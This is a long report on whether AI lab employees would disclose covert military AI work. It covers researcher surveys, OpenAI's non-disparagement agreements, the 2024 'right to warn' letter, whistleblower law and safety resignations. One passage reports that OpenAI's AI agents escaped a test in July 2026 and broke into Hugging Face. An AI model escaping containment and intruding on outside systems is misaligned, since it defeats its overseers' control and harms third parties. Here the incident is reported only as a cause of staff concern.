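Respondents chose milder actions than the press coverage of Maven might suggest. Of all participants, 36 percent would ask to join the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. Those who read about disaster relief most often said they would ask to join, while those who read about the battlefield most often chose to avoid the project. Some in the battlefield group would express concern to a superior.

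Aiken and colleagues took their list of actions from the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The list included speaking out against the decision "to the media or online", either openly or anonymously. Speaking out openly was one of the three least popular actions, along with joining a public protest and resigning or threatening to resign. Speaking out anonymously was no more popular than the two most common forms of protest, avoiding the project and complaining to a superior.

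For both battlefield contracts and back-office work, most of the actions participants chose were against the bid. This somewhat exaggerates the opposition, because the list offered seven ways to object and only two to show support, and an objector who ticked several boxes could be counted several times.

### What opponents said they would do

The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed sounded much more determined. If their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent of those who saw the question said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out openly to the media or online. Only opponents answered the follow-up question about actions, and 75 percent of them said they would avoid the project themselves, while 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to. These figures imply that about 74 percent of respondents opposed the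 weapons and roughly a third of the opponents would speak out openly.

The difference from CSET's results has several likely causes. Most people object far more to an autonomous weapon than to a headset. Most of the conference authors worked at universities, where public criticism is normal, while CSET's respondents all worked for companies. CSET also asked everyone its question, including people who liked the project.

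The contrast with Google is far greater. The 31 percent in the survey is more than 2,000 times the share of Alphabet's employees who resigned over Maven. Part of the gap exists because Maven did not involve weapons that fired on their own, many of Alphabet's employees never work on AI, and the survey option combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is a much smaller sacrifice. Still, it would be unwise to expect close to a third of a laboratory's staff to leave over a contract. The students in Bocchiaro's experiment also predicted far more defiance than others in the same position showed.

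CSET's question about willingness measured what respondents expected to do on an imaginary project. Nobody in the experiment had to accept or refuse a real assignment, so CSET overstates what the question shows when it calls it a measure of behavior, in contrast to RAND's question about comfort. Stated willingness may still be a better guide to behavior than comfort is.

Even the boldest options in these lists don't involve the kind of disclosure that treaty verification would need. None mentioned handing over documents, breaking a secrecy law or contacting a foreign or international body. A person can criticize a contract to a journalist without revealing anything confidential, and a company's bid for Pentagon work is often already public.

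### Whom they trusted

A treaty body would ask insiders to trust an international organization over their own government, so respondents' views of such institutions matter. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, and compared the results with 2,000 US adults' answers to similar questions in 2018. The scale runs from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

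| Organization | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| An intergovernmental research organization, such as CERN, the European physics laboratory | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| Non-governmental scientific organizations | 2.12 | 1.35 |

The researchers' trust score for the US military comes from 56 people who did their research in the United States. Their average was below 1, the score for "not too much" trust, while the public rated the military among the most trustworthy organizations on the list. The researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did.

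This is encouraging for treaty designers, and the pattern was not confined to Americans. Respondents who took their first degree in China gave the Chinese military an average rating of 1.01 and the United Nations 1.85. American graduates gave the US military 0.92 and the United Nations 1.73. But each average comes from 16 to 22 people, and 60 of the 66 people who rated the Chinese military did their research in the United States. Researchers who stayed in China, especially those who joined a national program there, could easily feel differently. People who trust the United Nations to guide AI well also may not trust it to protect an informant's identity.

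CSET's respondents also trusted international bodies more than the US military. More than three quarters trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted US technology companies in general that much. People often think better of the institution they know, and the result suggests a loyalty to employers that might lead a worried engineer to complain to a manager before anyone else.

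The same conference authors rated the development of treaties against the misuse of autonomous weapons at 2.47 on a similar scale, where 2 meant "somewhat important" and 3 "very important". They gave the lowest rating of the 13 issues, 1.77, to reducing the risks of US-China competition. Sixty-eight percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. The survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, trustworthy and faithful to their operators' intentions, so the figure does not show how many feared losing control of advanced AI.

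### Small groups and low response rates

The 42 percent figure for the American battlefield contract comes from about 8 of 19 people. Its standard error is about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.42 × 0.58 / 19), which gives a 95 percent interval of about 20 to 64 percent. The Wilson method, which works better for small groups, gives 23 to 64 percent. The result is therefore compatible with anywhere from a quarter to well over half of such professionals being willing.

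The same method gives an interval of 65 to 95 percent for American disaster relief. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the contracts is more certain than either percentage. All of this assumes that the respondents were a random sample of the group the researchers wanted to describe, which is doubtful when 96 percent of that group did not reply.

In CSET's survey, 24 percent of respondents had a negative view of Pentagon work. If professionals with that view were half as likely as others to respond, the true share would be about 39 percent. If they were twice as likely to respond, because they were angry and wanted to be heard, the true share would be about 14 percent. We cannot tell from the replies which case is closer to the truth.

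Aiken and colleagues looked for signs of this problem. They removed references to defense and security from some invitations and found no discernible change in the response rate, which suggests that the topic did not deter many people. Respondents also resembled the people invited in company size and location. But the researchers could not compare the political opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't, and they warned that their results were not definitive.

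With 1,178 replies, RAND's survey has a chance error of only about 3 percentage points on figures for its whole sample. But about 99 percent of those invited did not respond, and engineers who dislike the Pentagon may have been less willing to take part in a study it paid for. A larger sample would not correct that bias. Zhang and colleagues had the highest response rate, 17 percent. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found that respondents were more often academics and had less-cited work. Their results are therefore probably less informative about senior staff in industry, who would be among the most valuable witnesses to a covert program.

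Dozens of respondents said they would do defense work, so samples like these are enough to reject the claim that all AI professionals refuse it. Researchers can also use them to compare groups within a randomized experiment, at least for the kind of person who replied. The broad ordering of tasks is fairly credible too, because respondents in three differently recruited samples objected most to lethal uses and least to support work. The samples cannot establish what share of the industry would accept a given contract or whether opinion differs between companies.

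These surveys are particularly poor at measuring rare behavior. About 118 people took part in CSET's experiment. Even if none had chosen a particular action, the true share of people who would choose it could have been as high as 2.5 percent, or 1 in 40. The resignation rate over Maven was closer to 1 in 7,100. A treaty body might need only one or two informants in a program of several hundred people, and no survey of this size could detect such a rare willingness to inform.

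### Newer surveys

In October 2025, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* still described research on this subject as limited. Apart from anecdotal cases, it identified only one contemporary study of how much ethical concerns affect AI companies' willingness to work with the Pentagon.

The newer surveys cover other groups. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili (2026) reports on a project that surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts about advanced AI, including the chance of losing control of it. These respondents might one day run or oversee a national program, but they are not lab staff deciding whether to join one.

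*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, some of whom will presumably work in AI. The design is unusually helpful because it compared what people said with where they had applied for jobs. The questionnaire asked first about companies and then about ethical concerns, including the use of the respondent's labor for military purposes. If respondents were strongly concerned about military use but had shown interest in a company with known military contracts, such as Alphabet or Amazon, the questionnaire pointed out the conflict and asked them to explain it.

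Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Those with ethical concerns often justified acting against them by saying they needed money or could not avoid unethical employers. One said they would accept "an internship from Satan" to escape homelessness. The sample was small, and respondents volunteered without pay. Unpaid surveys tend to attract socially engaged people, so students in general may care even less about these issues when they look for work. Experienced AI researchers have more choice of employer than students do, so they can less easily justify such choices as necessary.

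None of these five surveys can substitute for a poll of frontier lab staff during the contract disputes of 2026. Many of the people now at those labs were still at school or university in 2020, and the companies have since changed their policies on military work.

### Willingness in practice

In 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for the JEDI cloud contract, but it bid anyway and won the following year. Aiken and colleagues found that just over half of their respondents had at some point worked for an organization with Pentagon contracts, and half of those had worked on the projects directly. They also cite former Google scientist Jack Poulson's analysis of federal contracts from 2016 to 2020, which found no systematic split between Silicon Valley and Washington.

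In June 2025, four technology executives gave a more public sign of willingness to do defense work by accepting commissions as lieutenant colonels in the US Army Reserve. They formed Detachment 201, a new unit that would advise the Army on technology part-time. The four were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

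The executives' willingness to wear a uniform shows how much the public attitude of the industry's leaders had changed in seven years, since Google's executives tried to keep a small Pentagon contract out of the news. It is little evidence of what their employees thought, because the four volunteers the Army chose were all senior and wealthy and could serve without giving up their careers. Palantir was already a major defense contractor, and OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in the same month, so critics asked about conflicts of interest.

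The commissions add a formal duty to these executives' existing loyalties. Army officers swear an oath to the Constitution, and reservists are subject to military law while on duty. An employee who objected to a military project might hesitate to complain to a manager who was also an Army officer, even if the manager had no role in it.

### From willingness to disclosure

All of these surveys measure attitudes to defense work, mostly work that respondents know about and can decline. Their answers are not enough to infer how loyal they would be when working in secret, or how willing they would be to disclose that work. An engineer who would never build a weapon may still regard leaking a state secret as a betrayal. Another may gladly join a military program to protect her country, then be appalled to learn that it violates an agreement her country has signed.

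Attitudes to defense work affect who would work in a covert program. CSET's respondents reported that concerns about the Pentagon had most often influenced where they worked and which projects they took, so a national program would probably have few objectors. Voss and Ryseff (2022), in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, analyzed official documents from both communities and found that they differed most in how much they emphasized a sense of duty. Staff recruited into the military's culture, or trained in it, might feel a stronger obligation to keep its secrets, although official documents show the values an organization promotes better than those its members hold.

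Even without need-to-know rules, workers may not know what their work is for. CSET's respondents worked in ordinary companies, where they could usually have asked who was funding their projects, but only 17 percent always knew, and 31 percent knew more than half the time.

A survey could ask the missing question of whether people with security clearances would report a treaty violation to an international inspector, but their answers would be hard to trust. Employees who would report a violation have good reason not to say so, particularly if the Pentagon paid for the survey, and loyal employees who say they never would might change their minds if they saw one.

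## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and the rules that followed

The surveys of 2019 to 2021 were too small to detect the rare worker who would give up a great deal to speak out. In 2024, one such worker at OpenAI turned down an exit agreement, even though doing so could have cost him most of what he owned. Weeks later, he and 12 others published a letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks. The letter discussed the dangers of advanced AI in general and did not mention military contracts.

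### OpenAI's exit agreements

Technology companies often pay staff largely in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose their vested equity.

Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. She wrote that the agreement banned criticism for life and barred signers from even acknowledging that it existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

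Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle artificial general intelligence (AI that could do anything a person can) responsibly. He risked losing his equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. The New York Times put that equity at about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. We rarely know so exactly how much an AI worker was prepared to give up to remain free to criticize an employer.

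Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after Vox's report. In the statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But a threat like this can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

Vox's second report, on 22 May, cast doubt on the apology. It drew on what Gizmodo described as hundreds of leaked documents. One separation letter, in an extract posted by the blogger Hasnain, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed it. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Altman's signature was on incorporation documents from April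 2023. This does not prove that he knew about the provision, because executives sign many papers they have not read closely. But in a court declaration in April 2025, reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its rival Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known.

OpenAI backed down within days, saying it would not cancel vested equity and would contact former employees to release them from their promises. Bloomberg reported that the release covered one-directional agreements, in which only the employee had promised not to criticize the other party. One contributor to *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubted that everyone had received the message and pointed out that anyone still bound by an agreement could not say so.

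The insiders who gave Vox the documents disclosed confidential company information and won a change of policy in about a week. However, they revealed how OpenAI treated its staff and did not have to publish anything about its models.

### What the signers asked for

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

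The signers argued that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, the signers wrote, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable". But confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower law mainly protected reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

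They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. **Criticism.** A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. **Anonymous reporting.** It would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees could reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. The word "verifiably" matters because an employee would not have to take the company's word that nobody could trace a report.
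3. **Open discussion.** It would let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **Confidential information.** It would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest. Under it, employees should keep their freedom to take concerns to the public as long as no adequate anonymous process for raising them exists. The signers accepted that once such a process exists, employees should use it first, though they could still go public if it failed. The process must also lead to regulators and an independent organization, so a hotline that reached only managers would not count. In all cases, the signers accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

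The signers did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee and her company could easily disagree, and she would lose her job if a court or arbitrator sided with the company. The principle also covers only retaliation by companies. A company can promise not to fire or sue an engineer, but it cannot protect her from prosecution for revealing classified information, which the signers did not discuss.

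The signers dissented and asked for the right to disclose, but their letter revealed no confidential facts about a model or an incident. The columnist Casey Newton titled his Platformer article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, but that was a judgment rather than a confidential fact.

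### Seven names and six blanks

Thirteen people signed, and six of them withheld their names.

| Affiliation given in the letter | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Currently at OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Formerly at OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Currently at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer who listed a current job at a frontier lab. Anonymity was much more common among signers who still had such a job (four of five) than among those who had left (two of eight). If employment had made no difference, at least four of the six anonymous signers would have been current employees about 9 percent of the time by chance. The pattern fits fear of retaliation, which some signers said they felt, but the group is too small to establish that as the reason. Current employees might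 also have wanted to avoid quarrels with colleagues. The two anonymous former employees may have worried about future jobs, or about whether OpenAI had released them from their agreements.

Research on earlier whistleblowers suggests that the fear was reasonable. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unknown. Only 13 percent reported anonymously, but the true share is probably higher because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. The sample also leaves out cases where nobody spoke up.

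We can infer almost nothing from the thirteen signatures about how many lab employees agreed with the letter, since we do not know how many people the organizers approached or how many refused. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. That letter was far safer to sign, because nearly everyone else was signing it and it supported the executive who was likely to return. Only four current OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter, but the difference reflects the risk of signing and how signers were recruited, as well as what employees believed.

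### Trade secrets, security and the hotline

Companies have reason to object to letting employees disclose confidential information. A description of how a model works may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and an employee with a grievance could call almost anything a risk. The signers partly addressed this objection by excluding trade secrets from the third principle, but they did not repeat the exclusion in the fourth, where it would matter most. A blanket exclusion, however, would let companies withhold evidence that outsiders need by claiming it is secret. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article about algorithmic bias, describes this problem and proposes whistleblower protection as one remedy.

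Security is a harder problem because an employee who published the details of a weak safeguard might help someone exploit it, including a foreign government. This is a good reason to send such reports to a regulator first, which the signers accepted for cases where an adequate process exists. It is a weaker reason to keep them inside the company, whose own security may be the problem. US senators later drafted a federal bill on AI whistleblowers, and one of the main things it would let employees report is a security lapse that could allow a foreign entity to steal advanced AI.

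OpenAI replied that it already had suitable channels. It told Axios, in *OpenAI insiders' call*, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. DeepMind did not immediately comment. The signers had already objected that employees could take their concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

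The evidence on internal channels is mixed. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, cites research finding that internal reporters account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people who report anything do so internally, so this figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US firms, which found that more reports were associated with fewer fines and lawsuits. Internal channels can evidently fix some problems, but they are least suited to a danger that the company's leaders already know about and have decided to accept.

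### What the companies changed

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal reporting policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has 13 pages, up from three in the first version, and treats AI safety as a separate category of concern. Employees can use a hotline to exchange messages with the company anonymously. They may also report to regulators, the police, Congress and other outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. The company promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and normally to provide an update within 30 days.

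OpenAI still lists unauthorized disclosure, "including media leaks", as misconduct. Only an appendix for the European Union (EU) describes limited circumstances in which the law may protect someone who goes to the press. OpenAI has adopted much of the second principle but not the fourth. When someone reports a safety concern, compliance staff check whether the right people made the relevant decision with enough information, and may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but the report does not start a formal investigation. AIWI judged that the new policy addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations at least partly, but found no appeal process and no clear way to enforce the company's promises in court beyond what the law already required.

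The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) scores nine companies from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Its items below are the closest to the letter's demands.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports exempt from non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
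| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going public as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall score for the policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

These scores need careful interpretation. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its own policy describes such a system. A 0 may also mean only that the institute found no information. Google scored 10 for protecting public disclosure, but it had not published a full policy, so outsiders cannot easily check that score.

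In July 2024 Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and it has published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework. The letter's first principle, that companies should not bar criticism about risks, has made less progress elsewhere. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

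Among the Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0 and Alibaba 0.5. According to the institute, China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially on AI safety. An international agreement would need informants in China as much as in the United States.

### What the law allows

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids contracts that impede reports to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

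The complaint could challenge OpenAI's contracts, but securities law is an indirect way to raise AI safety concerns. It mainly helps insiders who believe a company has misled investors. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main securities law on retaliation, does not protect people who report only inside the company.

Lawmakers have since written rules for AI in particular. The table shows who may report what to whom.

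| Rule | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Classified information or an international body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Employees who report to the SEC | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC | Neither |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for breaches of the act | Catastrophic danger; breaches of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague able to investigate | Neither |
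| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive, since August 2026 | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer; national or EU authorities; the public in limited cases | EU bodies only; no cover for classified information |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in the US Senate | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; neglect of serious dangers; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior | Neither |

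California's SB 53 came closest to accepting the signers' argument that a danger can be worth reporting even if it isn't illegal. It lets covered employees report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

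Few people qualify for this broader protection. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that the limits of this group are unclear. An engineer who trains models but does no safety work might not qualify. Earlier drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Employees who don't qualify can still rely on an older state law when they report a legal violation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says whistleblowers who sue cannot count on compensatory or punitive damages, though they can recover lawyers' fees if they win.

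SB 53 would be of little use to someone in a covert federal program. The statute excludes lawful activity of the federal government, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A program could break an international agreement and still be lawful at home if Congress had never written the agreement into domestic law. California also cannot authorize anyone to release federally classified information.

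EU law has the broadest list of protected people and comes nearest to the fourth principle. An insider may be protected for going public if she reported the matter and the authorities took no proper action in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if she has reason to expect that an official report would lead to retaliation or destruction of evidence. She can also report to EU bodies, which stand above her own government. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the directive does not override national rules on classified information.

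Senator Chuck Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay and damages, and no employment contract could remove these rights. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

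It limited protection to a "lawful act" of disclosure and did not mention classified information. A contractor on a secret program might be able to take her concern to Congress through existing lawful routes and then claim protection against her employer. She would have no protection if she sent a classified file to a journalist or a foreign inspector.

### Whether lab staff know and trust their channels

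Legal rights help only people who know about them and believe they will work. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs and says a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. One former insider said managers automatically learned which employees had taken internal whistleblowing training.

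AIWI doesn't report how many people it questioned or give any percentages, so its findings cannot show how common distrust is. People who talk to a whistleblower organization may also be unusually worried. The labs could produce better evidence by surveying all their staff, but the Future of Life Institute gave every company a 0 for measuring how well its reporting system works.

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger, anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns people might raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. The researchers were still collecting answers in June 2026. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. The researchers use questions about industry details to screen out impostors. They do not plan to compare companies.

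Until they publish results, the nearest available figures come from the general workforce. *Trust @Work* (Outten & Golden, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans. Of these, 22 percent said they had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work, and 33 percent said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting problems. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Its respondents were not AI staff, who have more equity to lose but can often find another job more easily.

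## Resignations over safety, 2024 to 2026

Six of the seven people who signed the "right to warn" letter by name had already left OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Former employees can't be dismissed, and OpenAI had dropped its threat to their vested equity shortly before the letter appeared. Since then, resignation has become the most visible form of dissent at the frontier labs. People's reasons for leaving vary, as does what they gave up, though headlines tend to attribute the exits to safety. The eight people below all explained in their own words why they left.

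### Three departures from OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

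Leike left one of the most senior safety jobs in the industry, but he had a similar one at Anthropic by the end of the month. OpenAI dissolved his old team.

William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, left in February 2024 after three years at the company, clearly over safety. In written testimony to the US Senate that September, he said he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own.

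Steven Adler's reasons for leaving OpenAI are a little less clear. He left in November 2024 after four years of safety work and said nothing in public until late January 2025, when he posted that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and that no lab knew how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He described the race to build general AI as a very risky gamble, but he did not say outright that this was why he had left.

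### Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from early 2025. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, his work there included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. When he resigned, he posted the letter he had sent to his colleagues. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his time at the company and had achieved what he hoped to. He said the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

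Sharma came closest to criticizing Anthropic when he remarked that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In the longer extracts in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, he says he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. He planned to study poetry, return to Britain and become "invisible" for a time. He named no decision or project that Anthropic had mishandled, so his resignation is weak evidence of a protest over safety, even though he led a safety team.

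Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in an essay for the New York Times, objecting to the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she wrote that advertising built on such an archive could manipulate people in ways nobody yet had the tools to understand. Hitzig wanted to protect users from a business model, which is a different concern from military use or loss of control. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would probably not cover this kind of advertising.

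### Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X on 8 or 9 September 2026 (reports differ) that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". In posts reproduced in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he said many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

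Coxon also gave up stock by resigning. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests, and he left after four, he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He criticized OpenAI, his previous employer, at least as harshly as Anthropic, although he still held OpenAI equity, which might have given him a reason to damage Anthropic. Zvi, in *AI #195*, later noted that he had pledged to donate his equity. Mills points out that people who resigned earlier, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

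Coxon's decision to resign owed much to public information. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the incident in late August. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, says Coxon described reading that report as a moment of shock. He told Mills he feared that the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to skip steps in overseeing its models, but that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He therefore had no breach to report when he resigned.

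His posts had more than 115 million views within about a day. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the executives' statements increased.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October and wrote an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He cited OpenAI's publicly known failure to keep its AI under control during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security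 of its research systems and working more with outside testers.

Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left around the end of August but did not explain why until late November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He describes how loyalty can weaken caution even in well-meaning people. Employees who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He says the company at first doubted whether it should do research on making models more capable at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

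### What the eight revealed

It seems plausible that people who resign over safety offer judgments and warnings without disclosing confidential information. The table lists what these eight people gave up and what non-public information they released.

| Person and employer | Main objection | Known cost | Non-public information released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI | Products came before safety | A senior post, though he soon had a similar one | His team was short of computing power |
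| Saunders, OpenAI | The company could not be trusted to act responsibly alone | A research job | Past security flaws, in Senate testimony |
| Adler, OpenAI | The race to general AI | A research job, if he left for this reason | None reported |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Many crises; pressure on people's values | Leadership of a team | None reported |
| Hitzig, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | A research job | None reported |
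| Coxon, Anthropic | The race to superintelligence | All his Anthropic equity, two months before any vested | Colleagues' private fears |
| Robinson, OpenAI | Too little care | Leadership of transparency work | None reported |
| Zarkesh, Anthropic | Staying ahead at the expense of safety principles | Leadership of a team | How the company's strategy shifted, in general terms |

The hypothesis mostly holds, with Saunders as the clearest exception. He told senators that for long periods OpenAI had security flaws that would have let him, or hundreds of other employees, bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This was serious confidential information of the kind a treaty body would want. But he disclosed it to a legislature, described the flaws in the past tense, and left out details that a thief could use.

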